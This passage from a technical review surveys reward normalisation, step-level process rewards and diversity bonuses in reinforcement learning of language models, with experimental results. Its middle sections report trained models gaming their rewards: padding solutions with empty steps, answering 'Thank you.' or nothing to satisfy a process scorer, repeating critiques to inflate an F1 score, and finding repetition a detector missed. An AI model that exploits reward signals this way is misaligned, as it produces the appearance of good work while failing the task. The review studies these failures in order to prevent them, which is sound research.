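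With pass-or-fail tasks, a bonus with a modest weight still cannot rank a failure above a success. Before the batch step, a success gets at least 2 more units of advantage from the task reward than a failure does. In a group of eight, two normalised bonus scores can differ by at most 4, so a failure can rank above a success only if the bonus weight is above 0.5.

The last row of the table describes the method from *CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026). GRPO's divisor depends on both how much each reward varies and how the rewards correlate. In an example with three rewards, one reward's variance makes up 91% of the sum inside the square root. CorrGRPO instead divides by the square root of the sum of the correlations, leaving out rewards that don't vary. This keeps the designer's weights but also the rewards' original units, so multiplying every reward by 100 would make every advantage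 100 times larger.

### The step that can bring the problem back

GDPO's normalisation over the batch keeps advantages from growing as designers add more rewards. Liu and colleagues found that training without this step sometimes failed to converge. The step divides every advantage in the batch by the same number, so it doesn't change the relative influence of different groups, but that number depends on how many groups contain both successes and failures.

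If q is the share of mixed groups, w is the weight of the bonus, and the bonus varies in every group but is uncorrelated with success, the divisor is about √(q + w²). With w at 0.1 and half the groups mixed, the largest advantage in the tied example rises only from 0.14 to 0.20. If just 1% of groups are mixed, it rises to 1.0, and if none are, it reaches 1.41, as under GRPO. A small weight therefore does little to limit the bonus's effect at the start of training on very hard tasks, when nearly every attempt fails.

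### What the GDPO experiments found

Liu and colleagues compared GDPO with GRPO on three kinds of task. In the tool-calling experiment, they trained Qwen2.5 models for 100 steps, with one reward for calling the right tools and another for using the required format. Averaged over five runs, the 1.5-billion-parameter model reached 32.8% accuracy with GDPO and 30.2% with GRPO, and it used the correct format 80.7% of the time with GDPO and 76.3% with GRPO. The 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy was 40.9% with GDPO and 39.2% with GRPO.

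GRPO without the division reached 29.3% accuracy with the smaller model but never produced the correct format. Liu and colleagues attribute this to instability. Another possible explanation is that the division had been helping the model learn the format. The correctness reward had a range of 6 and the format reward a range of 1. When attempts tie on correctness, GRPO turns any difference in format into a full-strength signal, as it does with distinctness. This amplification is harmful for a noisy bonus but may be useful when the smaller reward measures something the designer needs.

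On mathematics problems, the models received one reward for a correct answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens. Within about 100 steps, the 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model learned to keep its answers short, while its correctness fell. Correctness later recovered, but with GRPO it began to decline again after about 400 steps, and the longest answers became much longer. Liu and colleagues call this a partial training collapse and attribute it to inaccurate advantages. With GDPO, correctness kept improving until training ended at 500 steps.

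On problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, this model scored 29.4% with GDPO and 23.1% with GRPO. It had scored 29.8% before training, so GDPO largely preserved its accuracy. The share of answers that were too long fell from 91.5% to 6.5% with GDPO and 10.8% with GRPO. These results favour GDPO, but GDPO differs from GRPO in both the separate normalisation and the batch step, so the comparison doesn't establish which one prevented the later decline.

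The coding experiment trained a 7-billion-parameter model with a main reward for passing tests and secondary rewards for keeping answers short and avoiding program errors. On CodeContests, a set of competition problems, both methods passed 65.6% of tests, but GDPO produced fewer overlong answers (15.8% versus 19.3%) and fewer programs with errors (2.5% versus 3.9%).

Other comparisons are less favourable to GDPO. Hu and colleagues trained four sizes of a coding model on seven rewards, including one for how closely a program's syntax tree matched a reference solution's. GDPO's average pass rate was within 0.2 percentage points of GRPO's for the three smaller models and 1.6 points higher for the largest. CorrGRPO beat the better of the two by 0.8 to 2.6 points at every size.

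In *What Broke & Why*, Verma (2026) tried a similar method with five rewards for a search agent. None of the four versions beat a single combined reward that credited good behaviour only when the answer was correct. Verma argues that the rewards were too closely related, because thorough searching tends to improve answers but also costs more. Normalising the cost separately would give it more influence against correctness. However, one version crashed or became unstable and another ran out of memory, so this is weaker evidence than if all four had run properly and still fallen short.

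### Ranks instead of standard deviations

In *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), Song, Wu and colleagues extend separate normalisation to rewards for single rounds. They train a model to talk with simulated dementia patients, and reward both the conversation as a whole and each reply that reduces distress or resistance. In most rounds many attempts tie at zero, and a single success then gives all the others a negative advantage. Song and colleagues replace the normalised scores with ranks, spaced evenly from −1 to +1, and give tied attempts their average rank.

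They say that ranking avoids the penalty for tied attempts, but it only makes the penalty smaller. With rewards of 0, 0, 0 and 1, ranking changes the usual scores of −0.58 and +1.73 to −0.33 and +1, which are still in a ratio of one to three. Ranks limit how much an extreme score affects the other differences in the group, but they don't help with tiny differences in distinctness, since the four scores in the tied example become 0, +1, −1 and 0.

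### Adding, multiplying and gating

Designers can also limit a bonus through the reward formula. In the table below, r is the task reward, d is the bonus score, and the weight w is 0.1. The last column uses the simple program (task score 1.0, complexity 0.2) and the elaborate program (task score 0.8, complexity 0.9) from the previous section.

| Method | Reward | All attempts score 0 | All attempts score 1 | Simple and elaborate program |
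|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding | r + wd | Bonus decides | Bonus decides | 1.02 and 0.89 |
| Multiplying directly | rd | No signal | Bonus decides | 0.20 and 0.72 |
| Multiplying by a small factor | r(1 + wd) | No signal | Bonus decides | 1.02 and 0.87 |
| Gating on full success | r + wd if r = 1, otherwise r | No signal | Bonus decides | 1.02 and 0.80 |

Direct multiplication ranks the worse program first, because doubling the complexity raises the product as much as doubling the task reward. If the task is pass or fail, gating and multiplying by 1 + wd give the same reward. They differ when programs can earn partial credit, because multiplying also gives partly correct programs a small bonus. Multiplying by diversity also caused the problem in the earlier example with answers A, B and C. GX-Chen and colleagues find that adding the bonus instead can reduce such distortions, but the result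 is then extremely sensitive to the bonus's scale.

Multiplying and gating both remove the bonus when every attempt fails completely. This prevents the model from learning to fail in more distinctive ways, but it also leaves the model with nothing to learn from on its hardest tasks. A bonus added to the task reward still encourages the model to try something else, although a different attempt isn't necessarily closer to a solution.

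None of these formulas limits the bonus when every attempt succeeds. Under GRPO, Gwak and Ritter's weight cancels in unanimous groups, even though they give the bonus only to answers that agree with the majority. *DSDR* treats the resulting signal as a benefit, since it lets the model keep learning about variety from tasks it has mastered. *ExTra* (2026) keeps that signal but adds a novelty bonus to the advantage after normalisation, so the weight still controls the bonus's size when every answer is correct. Wrong answers get no bonus, so novelty cannot rank them above correct ones.

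Liu and colleagues also tested gating, by giving the reward for short answers only when the answer was correct. With GDPO, the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on AIME rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, while the share of overlong answers rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. Simply lowering the weight on this reward from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 had barely changed how often answers were too long. With GRPO, this may be partly because the weight cancels whenever all the attempts at a problem are equally correct.

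A gate can also change how the remaining rewards are normalised. *DECOMPOSER* (Kim, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) uses GDPO to train a model that turns digital music files into readable programs. A program that doesn't run gets a fixed penalty on both faithfulness and readability. If three working programs have readability scores of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 and a broken one gets −1, their normalised scores are 0.43, 0.57, 0.72 and −1.72, so even the least readable working program gets a positive score. Without the broken program, the three would get −1.22, 0 and +1.22.

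Song and colleagues apply their safety gate after normalisation so that it can't distort the other scores. The gate replaces an unsafe conversation's other advantages with a fixed negative number in every round. Safe conversations can score as low as −1 on each of five terms, so the fixed number must be below −5 to rank every unsafe conversation below every safe one.

### Subtracting the mean also changes a distinctness bonus

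The group's mean is normally a safe baseline because one attempt's reward doesn't depend on the others. With a distinctness bonus, however, an unusual program also raises the other attempts' rewards by making them more distinct. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, prove that subtracting the mean then penalises an attempt for raising the others' rewards.

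For a bonus based on average distance to the other attempts, GRPO without the division keeps only this fraction of the intended weight in the expected update, where K is the group size:

$$\frac{K-2}{2(K-1)}$$

The fraction is zero for two attempts, one third for four and three sevenths for eight, and it never reaches one half. With two attempts, the distance from A to B is the same as from B to A, so both get the same bonus. Subtracting the mean removes that bonus, and dividing by the standard deviation cannot restore it.

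Gao, Shi and colleagues checked the predictions with a 9-billion-parameter model choosing among four options of different quality. In all 12 runs with an exact prediction, the differences between the predicted and final probabilities added up to no more than 0.018. With two attempts per group, GRPO always settled on the best option, whether the diversity weight was 0, 1 or 5.

A designer can correct an added bonus by tripling its weight when there are four attempts, or multiplying it by seven thirds when there are eight, but no weight works with two. Changing the weight does not generally repair a bonus that multiplies quality by distance, as in DARLING, another method for training diverse models. With two attempts, that formula gives both answers zero advantage, whether they are two different good answers or two copies of one. The researchers' own correction, Team-GRPO, credits each attempt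 with its effect on the whole group's reward, including how much more distinct it makes the others.

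## Experiments on step and round rewards: gains, repetition and truncation

In controlled comparisons, rewarding every step or round has usually added at most a few percentage points of accuracy. Some failures were much larger than these gains and left models less accurate than before training.

### Gains over a single final reward

When Shao and colleagues introduced GRPO in 2024, they compared outcome supervision with process supervision by training a 1.3-billion-parameter model on mathematics. Process supervision scored slightly higher on both GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, and the harder MATH set.

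Du and colleagues ran a similar comparison for their sketching agent, a three-billion-parameter model that reads images and text. They scored the finished sketches with Long-CLIP, which measures how well an image matches a description. A version that drew everything in one go scored 0.281. Drawing in rounds, with the final reward copied to every round, raised the score to 0.286, and rewarding each round separately raised it to 0.298. The training reward used a different similarity measure, so the gain is unlikely to come from exploiting the training measure. But the differences are small, and the comparison doesn't show how much the scores vary between runs. The per-round version also received more information in training, because its reward compared every unfinished canvas with a reference.

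In mathematics, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *GRPO-VPS*, reward steps without a PRM. They cut each solution into segments at points where the model was uncertain about the next token. At the end of segment k, they append the known correct answer and measure the probability C_k that the model assigns to it. The advantage of that segment in solution i is

$$A_{i,k}=r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r)+\alpha\,(C_k-C_{k-1})$$

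where r is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, and α is 1.2. A segment that leaves the probability unchanged gets no bonus. The changes across a whole solution add up to at most 1, so padding cannot build up a large total. The table gives average accuracy and length over four benchmarks for two sizes of Qwen2.5-Math.

| Training method | 1.5B accuracy | 1.5B tokens | 7B accuracy | 7B tokens |
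|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 41.0% | 3,772 | 51.2% | 3,620 |
| GRPO without the division | 41.4% | 3,756 | 51.0% | 3,534 |
| GRPO with a PRM | 40.7% | 3,607 | 52.0% | 3,791 |
| GRPO-VPS | 43.6% | 3,355 | 52.3% | 3,121 |

GRPO-VPS does not divide by the standard deviation, so the second row is its closest baseline. Compared with that row, the step signal added 2.2 points for the smaller model and 1.3 for the larger one. The smaller model's gain was uneven, with its score rising from 44.4% to 55.0% on AMC 2023 (40 problems) but falling from 20.0% to 15.0% on AIME 2024 (30 problems). Its rise on MATH, from 70.5% to 72.2%, is more reliable. The answers also became shorter, but the printed lengths exceed the paper's own limit of 3,072 tokens, so they are best read as relative.

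Process rewards should help most when a model can easily reach the right outcome for bad reasons. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) study such a task in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*. A model reads two responses, writes a critique and chooses the better response, so a guess is right half the time. They compared the models' critiques with human-written ones and found flaws in the critiques behind 26% of the correct choices by Gemini 2.5 Pro and 44% of those by a specialised seven-billion-parameter judge.

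The paper added a bonus for critiques whose main points matched those in the human critiques, but gave it only when the choice was correct. Accuracy improved on all seven benchmarks. The paper reports averages of 61.6% without the bonus and 64.8% with it, but its seven individual scores with the bonus average 63.4%, so the gain is 1.9 points, not 3.2. Giving the bonus for wrong choices as well lowered the average to 62.8%, which modestly supports limiting it to correct ones.

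### Keeping the reward and changing the credit

Two other studies keep the reward the same and change how training distributes it over rounds. They show how much the distribution matters, but they can't show whether process rewards beat outcome rewards.

*When Credit Turns Against Tools* also tests how training with turn-level normalisation affects a model's use of tools. This method copies the final reward to every round before normalising it, which can discourage tool calls overall. In a run with a three-billion-parameter model, accuracy rose at first and then fell below that of a model trained without tools. The model kept calling tools about as often, but a shrinking share of its calls ran successfully. Giving every token equal weight added to the problem by turning the total credit for tool calls from positive to negative in 73.6% of batches.

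The paper's remedy raises the advantage of tool-call tokens and has two other components. One compares the average rewards of trajectories that used a tool and trajectories that answered the same problem directly, then adjusts the tokens that begin each kind of response. The other trains the model to imitate its own earlier tool calls from correct trajectories. Average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 28.6% to 33.2% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and from 39.9% to 43.5% for a 3-billion-parameter model. Plain GRPO without tools reached 28.3% and 36.4%, so the smaller model had gained almost nothing from tools under turn-level normalisation.

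Removing any one component from the smaller model's training lowered accuracy by about three points, but using any two raised it less than two points above the baseline. The components may work much better when all are used together, or accuracy may vary a lot between runs. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, the full method raised the success rate from 56.8% to 67.2%, but GiGPO, which compares actions taken from identical states, had already reached 65.0%.

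Li and colleagues tested Turn-PPO on WebShop and on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. They compared its average reward with those of GRPO and ordinary PPO, whose critic makes a prediction at every token.

| Task and model | GRPO | PPO by token | Turn-PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop, Qwen2.5-3B | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| WebShop, Qwen3-1.7B, reasoning off | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| WebShop, Qwen3-1.7B, reasoning on | Crashed | 0.54 | 0.55 |
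| Sokoban, Qwen2.5-3B | Crashed | 1.93 | 2.29 |
| Sokoban, Qwen2.5-7B | Crashed | 2.90 | 3.74 |

For the WebShop run that crashed, Li and colleagues tried removing GRPO's division by the standard deviation, removing the KL penalty, and using more varied problems in each batch. The last change delayed the crash, but none prevented it. They attribute the crash to giving every round the same advantage and to noise in comparisons between sampled trajectories. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations, because a critic addresses both.

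Turn-PPO's advantage over ordinary PPO could also come from more than one difference. Turn-PPO clips whole responses instead of single tokens, and it can use a discount below 1. A discount of 0.99 per step leaves 95% of a reward after five rounds but only about 0.004% after 1,000 tokens, so Li and colleagues had to keep the discount at 1 for the token version.

### Easy steps, repeated

The best-known failure of step rewards is padding. In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics with PPO. A correct answer earned a reward of 5, and every step also earned its PRM score, between 0 and 1. The model solved 24.9% of the MATH test problems before training and 30.6% after training on correctness alone. With the PRM scores added, it solved 11.2% after one pass through the training data.

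Its solutions had turned into long lists of very short steps, some of them a single word or an emoji. In one example, the PRM gave these steps scores of 0.12 to 0.20, and the solution's total reward was 146.42. These scores were low, but the PRM could not score a step below zero, so every extra step increased the total, and 34 empty steps at 0.15 each were worth more than a correct answer.

This is the simplest form of the incentive on trajectory length, because every additional step that scores above zero adds to the total reward. Under the normalisation from *DeepSeekMath*, a step must score above the average to add reward, which discourages the emptiest steps but still rewards easy, correct ones. Gao and colleagues found that this normalisation delayed the damage. Accuracy was 29.7% after two passes through the data and 12.4% after five, so a shorter experiment would have shown little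 of the damage.

They proposed two remedies. If p_k is the PRM score of step k, K is the number of steps and η is a threshold, the Clip method replaces each score with

$$r_k=\min(p_k-\eta,\,0)$$

A step can then lose reward but never gain any. The Delta method subtracts the next step's score from the current one:

$$r_k=\begin{cases}p_k-p_{k+1} & k<K-1\\ p_k & k=K-1\\ 0 & k=K\end{cases}$$

The last step gets no PRM reward because the check of the final answer already covers it. Suppose a four-step solution has scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.9, and η is 0.7.

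| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRM score | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 2.9 |
| Clip | 0 | 0 | −0.4 | 0 | −0.4 |
| Delta | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Delta, from this step onwards | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0 | |

Under Clip, another easy step adds nothing if it scores above the threshold and lowers the total reward if it scores below. Under Delta, the rewards from any step onwards add up to that step's own score, so later padding can't increase the credit for earlier steps. Delta subtracts the new score from the old one, the reverse of potential-based shaping, so the theoretical guarantee for potential-based shaping doesn't apply to it.

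Delta alone gives the model a small incentive to postpone its answer, because a step before the last can earn up to 1 from the PRM while the last step earns nothing. Applying Clip first removes this incentive, since it caps every score at zero.

Clip alone reached 30.3% on the test, Delta alone 30.7%, and the two together 31.4%. The combined result is 0.9 points above training on correctness alone, or 43 more problems solved out of 5,000. When the model sampled its answers instead of always choosing the most likely token, the combination scored 28.2% and correctness alone 27.1%. Clip and Delta prevented a collapse of nearly 20 points, but the PRM then added little to training on correctness alone.

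### Valuing a solution by its worst step

Summation can also cause trouble when the scorer is right about every step. *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) describes a nine-step attempt at a geometry problem. The first three steps are planning, and the other six carry out the plan with several mistakes. The paper's PRM gives negative scores to the steps it considers wrong.

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
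|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRM score | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.90 | −0.53 | 0.70 | −0.70 | −0.22 | −0.32 |
| Sum from this step onwards | 2.54 | 1.57 | 0.82 | −0.17 | −1.07 | −0.54 | −1.24 | −0.54 | −0.32 |
| Min-form credit | −0.70 | −0.70 | −0.70 | −0.70 | −0.70 | −0.70 | −0.70 | 0 | 0 |

With summed credit, the model learned to plan without ever solving the problem. Training strongly encourages the planning and discourages every step after it, including step 4, which the PRM rated 0.90.

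Cheng and colleagues call their alternative PURE. It borrows a rule that people already use when a PRM chooses among finished solutions, which is to rank each solution by its lowest step score. If w is the worst step, the credit for step t is

$$G_t=\begin{cases}\min(r_t,\dots,r_n) & t\le w\\ 0 & t>w\end{cases}$$

Steps up to the worst one share the blame for leading to it, and later steps get no credit either way. The software approximates this rule by reweighting the scores and then summing them as usual:

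$$r_i^{*}=\frac{e^{-r_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{-r_j/T}}\;r_i$$

A low temperature T puts nearly all the weight on the lowest score. At T = 0.1, the value used in training, the reweighted scores in the example add up to about −0.66, close to the true minimum of −0.70.

Training of Qwen2.5-Math-7B with summed credit collapsed at step 25. By step 80, average accuracy on five benchmarks had fallen to about 30%, from 39.5% before training. Rewarding correct final answers on a tenth of the problems didn't prevent this. Training with min-form credit and the same PRM stayed stable for more than 200 steps. Only the rule for combining the scores differed, which is good evidence that summation caused the early collapse.

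The next table gives average accuracy for three base models. The third column uses correct answers for all 8,000 training problems, and the last column combines the PRM with correct answers for about 800 of them.

| Base model | Before training | Correct answers only | PRM only, min-form | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6% | 43.8% | 45.6% | 47.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5% | 48.3% | 49.3% | 53.3% |
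| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5% | 40.6% | 40.3% | 43.3% |

On MATH-500, the versions with a PRM also needed only about 30% as many training steps to match the accuracy of the version without one. This could save a lot of compute where correct answers are scarce.

The headline figure of 53.3% is weaker than it looks because it depends heavily on the 40 problems of AMC 2023. The combined version scored 82.5% on them and the version trained on correct answers scored 60.0%, a difference of nine problems. On the other four benchmarks, the combined version averages 46.0% and the other version 45.3%. The gains for the other two base models remain above three points without AMC. All the figures come from the best checkpoint saved during training, so they don't show any later decline.

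### Outputs cut short

An extra step can never raise the minimum step reward, so min-form credit does not reward padding. It can reward stopping early, because each further step might lower the minimum. Cheng and colleagues saw outputs shrink in two ways.

One version subtracted a baseline, the average reward per step of the other solutions, from the reward for every step. Suppose two solutions each have a total process reward of 0.6, one in three steps and the other in six, and the baseline is 0.1. The totals become 0.3 and 0, so the shorter solution gets a higher reward although the PRM scored both equally. The model learned to write its whole solution as one very long step, so the PRM could no longer check it step by step. The baseline caused this, and replacing it with one based on tokens and a fixed maximum length solved the problem.

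The other failure came from the PRM itself. At step 270 of training on the PRM alone, process rewards rose while the share of correct answers fell sharply, because the model had begun to answer with phrases such as "Thank you." or with nothing at all. This happened in every experiment that relied on the PRM alone. A PRM of this type scores each step from the text up to that point, so it can't account for the missing solution, and it didn't penalise the polite phrase. Min-form credit delayed the gaming from step 25 to step 270, but no way of combining the scores can penalise an empty answer that the PRM scores well. Runs that also checked the model's answers against correct ones for a tenth of the problems remained stable.

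*PRPO* (Ding, Lv and colleagues, 2026) reports similar truncation in a seven-billion-parameter model trained on process advantages alone. The model's responses became shorter and ended up as meaningless strings. The paper suggests that the early part of a solution often scores below average, and that these small penalties add up. If 20 opening tokens each have an advantage of −0.2 and a later token has +1, the opening's advantages sum to −4, which outweighs the later reward. The model then becomes less likely to produce the opening and reach the rewarded token.

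Ding and colleagues present this as a hypothesis and acknowledge that their mathematical argument is incomplete. The hypothesis also requires that stopping early score better than continuing. If every possible opening scored equally badly, the penalties would cancel on average, like the low bar in pooled normalisation, and should not make the model shorten its output.

Their remedy, PRPO, adds the outcome to the advantage of every token:

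$$A_{i,t}=\frac{p_{i,t}-0.5}{0.289}+\big(R_i-\mathrm{mean}(R)\big)$$

Here p is the PRM score of the segment that contains the token, and R is the outcome reward, which is 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, apart from a penalty on long responses. The constants 0.5 and 0.289 are the mean and standard deviation of a score spread evenly between 0 and 1. Suppose half the group is correct, so that the outcome adds +1 or −1. A segment with a score of 0.3 then gets +0.31 in a correct solution and −1.69 in a wrong one, so a necessary step with a mediocre score is no longer penalized in a correct solution. But when every solution in the group is correct and short enough to avoid the length penalty, the outcome term is zero and again only the PRM score matters.

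The fixed constants turned out to be essential. Ding and colleagues also tried normalising the PRM scores with the mean and standard deviation of the sampled group. The best accuracy on MATH was 64.0%, close to the 64.4% with fixed constants, but accuracy fell to nearly zero from the sixth epoch. They attribute the drop to group normalisation penalising sound steps that score slightly below the rest. If the scores in a group are 0.95, 0.95, 0.95 and 0.80, group normalisation gives the last one −1.73, while the fixed constants give it +1.04. The risk grows as the model improves, because its scores bunch near the top. This is the most direct experimental evidence here that pooling step scores can be harmful, although it comes from one 1.5-billion-parameter model.

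PRPO depends just as strongly on where it cuts the text. It normally cuts at five points where the model was most uncertain. Accuracy was 29.8% with evenly spaced cuts and 2.4% with random cuts, compared with 61.2% for GRPO without step rewards. Ding and colleagues explain that a badly placed segment mixes correct and incorrect work, so any score for it is partly wrong.

### Repetition without summation

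Removing the sum over step rewards does not stop repetition if the scorer gives repetition a higher score. Wang, Wang and colleagues give each critique a single score for its overlap with the human critique, so there are no step rewards to add up. They first used recall, the share of the human critique's points that the model's critique mentions. The model wrote as many criticisms as it could, which raised the reward but lowered accuracy on the benchmarks.

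They switched to the F1 score, which combines recall with precision, the share of the model's points that match a human one. This worked for longer, but late in extended runs the model began to repeat identical critiques. Its responses grew very long, and its process reward rose while the accuracy of its choices fell.

The paper doesn't explain how repetition raised the score, but the scoring model could have produced this effect just by counting each copy. Suppose the human critique makes two points, and the model makes one of them plus an irrelevant one. Precision and recall are both 0.5, so F1 is 0.5, and the bonus requires more than 0.5. If the model repeats the matching point three more times, precision rises to 0.8 and F1 to 0.62. The researchers changed the scoring prompt so that it first checks for repeated arguments. They don't report a comparison with and without this check, so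 its effect is uncertain.

A check of the final answer can miss repetition too. Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of the process rewards in a run that also rewarded correct answers. At step 361, some long and highly repetitive responses began to pass as correct because only their final answers were checked. Training collapsed within five updates, at step 365. Adding a repetition detector and giving zero reward to the responses it flagged did not help much, because the model began to produce forms of repetition that the detector missed.

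### How the remedies fared in later comparisons

Ding and colleagues criticise PURE for discarding the information in the higher scores, but when they reran it, it came very close to PRPO on a 500-problem test from MATH.

| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 61.2% | 69.8% |
| GRPO plus the average step score | 64.0% | 71.0% |
| PURE | 64.2% | 71.4% |
| PRPO | 64.4% | 72.0% |

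PRPO solved one more problem than PURE with the smaller model and three more with the larger. PURE was trained for ten epochs at both sizes, with no reported collapse. The comparison is not quite even, because every method except PURE also had a penalty on responses longer than 1,024 tokens.

Averaging the step scores instead of summing them, as *SeekJudge* does (second row), worked nearly as well on this test as the more elaborate methods. It did worse when the model had many attempts at harder problems. Ding and colleagues gave the larger model between 8 and 128 attempts at each AIME 2024 problem. On average across these settings, the model solved 38% of the problems with the average step score, 53% with plain GRPO and 57% with either PURE or PRPO. With only 30 problems, the difference between PURE and plain GRPO is not very informative, but the 15-point drop from plain GRPO to the average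 step score is harder to dismiss.

In the *GRPO-VPS* experiments, adding a PRM to GRPO lowered average accuracy by 0.3 points for the smaller model and raised it by 0.8 for the larger. These results are much better than the collapse of 2024, but they are at best a small gain for running a second model throughout training. Neither of these 2026 papers uses Clip or Delta as a baseline, so they don't show whether those methods are still worthwhile with newer models and scorers.

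## Experiments on diversity bonuses

Designers add diversity bonuses because ordinary reinforcement learning tends to make a model's successful answers more alike. One sign is in pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a four-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics with plain GRPO as a baseline. Averaged over four sets of problems, pass@1 rose from 14.3% to 23.4%, but pass@128 rose only from 50.2% to 53.4%, and it fell slightly on two of the four sets. Training had mostly reduced the number of attempts the model needed to find answers it could already reach.

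### How training narrows a model's solutions

A stalled pass@k suggests that a model's solutions have narrowed, but they can also narrow while pass@k rises, because better accuracy raises pass@k too. Better accuracy can also raise the number of different correct solutions. Suppose a model solves the date task in 20% of attempts, using four methods equally often. After training, it succeeds in 90% of attempts, but 90% of its correct programs use one method and the rest are split evenly among the other three. The expected number of different working methods in eight attempts rises from 1.35 to 1.65, even though the model now relies heavily on one method.

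*Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* avoids this by looking only at correct answers. If q_c is the share of correct answers that use solution c, its measure of variety is

$$1-\sum_c q_c^2$$

This is the chance that two correct answers, picked at random, use different solutions. In the example it falls from 0.75 to 0.19.

The researchers applied the measure to ModeBench, their set of five kinds of task. In each kind, a program can check whether an answer is right and which solution it uses. Answers that differ only in wording count as the same solution. For example, a graph-colouring problem might have six valid colourings, and a number puzzle might have several calculations that reach the target.

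Researchers trained a three-billion-parameter model on each kind of task with three reinforcement learning methods, and ran each combination with five random seeds. Variety among correct answers fell in 14 of the 15 comparisons. The largest drop was in Python programming, where the model solved 73 of 128 test problems in more than one way before training and as few as 22 afterwards. This is strong evidence of collapse, because they measured the same model before and after training, and a change in accuracy alone can't cause the drop in variety.

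The researchers attribute the narrowing to sampling. A solution with a small early lead appears more often in the sampled groups, so training reinforces it more often, which makes it even more frequent. A solution that has become rare hardly ever appears in a group, so training has almost no chance to bring it back.

Much stronger models also concentrate on a few solutions. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July 2026, gave 1,024 answers to the harder graph-colouring problems. All were correct, but two answers to the same problem were identical 95.1% of the time. The Python problems have several hundred known solutions each on average, and 512 attempts found between one and four of them. The researchers had no earlier versions of such models to compare, so they couldn't tell how much of the concentration came from reinforcement learning.

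### Measuring how different two answers are

The bonus experiments discussed here all compare separate answers to the same prompt. None tests variety across the rounds of one trajectory, and *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) explicitly leaves training over several rounds to future work. The difference matters for a system like FlowReasoner, where a bonus for changing methods between rounds could discourage the model from keeping a good workflow.

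The measure of difference that takes the least compute uses an embedding model, which turns each text into a vector (a list of numbers). Texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The distance between two answers is usually one minus the cosine of the angle between their vectors. But the vector also reflects length, formatting and language, so changing any of these can increase the distance without adding an idea.

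Averaging the distances also favours clusters. If four answers lie on a line from 0 to 1, with two at each end, the average distance between pairs is 0.67. Spacing them evenly lowers the average to 0.56, although there are now four different answers instead of two.

Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses*, address this with a method called DQO. They put the similarities between all pairs of answers into a matrix L and use its determinant, which is the squared volume of the shape that the vectors span. A pair of near-duplicates flattens that shape, so the determinant is close to zero however far away the other answers are. Leaving out the KL penalty, the method maximises

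$$\sum_{i=1}^{k} r_i+\alpha\log\det(L+I)$$

for k answers with rewards r. The identity matrix I prevents the logarithm from falling towards minus infinity when two answers match.

Adding I makes training more stable, but it also softens the penalty for duplicates. The logarithm is 1.61 for four identical answers, 2.20 for two unrelated pairs of duplicates, and 2.77 for four unrelated answers. The pairs of duplicates therefore receive about half of the possible increase, whereas their plain determinant would be zero.

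Chen and colleagues compared the measures by training models to recommend a city and sampling 100 recommendations from each. The last column below is calculated from the published counts.

| Training | Most frequent cities | Different cities | Chance that two recommendations differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Tokyo 97 | 2 | 6% |
| Average distance | New Orleans 48, Asheville 37 | 4 | 62% |
| Determinant | Budapest 45, Chiang Mai 22, New Orleans 19 | 11 | 71% |

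Both bonuses helped substantially. The determinant bonus produced many more cities than the average-distance bonus, but seven of its eleven cities appeared only once, so the city counts overstate its advantage.

A third approach is to train a classifier to decide whether two answers mean the same thing. Li and colleagues use one in DARLING, where an answer's diversity is the share of the other answers that the classifier labels as different from it. Among four jokes about programming, two that use the same pun on "bug" each score 2/3, and the other two score 1. Rewording an answer doesn't raise its score if the classifier recognises the rewording, but a small difference counts in full if the classifier wrongly labels it as a new idea. The classifier's output also depends on its training labels, which came from people for general conversation and from a 70-billion-parameter language model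 for mathematics.

Structural measures compare parts of the answers instead. For mathematics, Hu and colleagues extract the formulas from each solution and compute the share that appear in no other solution in the group. A solution with five formulas, two of them unique, scores 0.4. A model could raise this score by adding an irrelevant formula, or by writing a familiar one in a form the software fails to match. The name "diversity reward" doesn't always show what is being measured, since FlowSteer, another workflow system, uses it for a reward based on structure.

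### DARLING: multiplying quality by diversity

DARLING multiplies each answer's quality score by its diversity score. Li and colleagues used it to train an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on 10,000 conversational prompts, sampling eight answers per prompt and scoring their quality with a learned reward model. They measured the trained model's quality by its win rate on AlpacaEval, where a judge model compares pairs of answers. They measured variety by the number of distinct answers it gave on NoveltyBench, a set of open-ended prompts.

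| Training | Win rate | Distinct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 31.9% | 5.28 |
| GRPO | 48.7% | 2.08 |
| GRPO without the division | 52.6% | 2.28 |
| DARLING with the division | 51.6% | 3.35 |
| DARLING | 55.2% | 5.49 |

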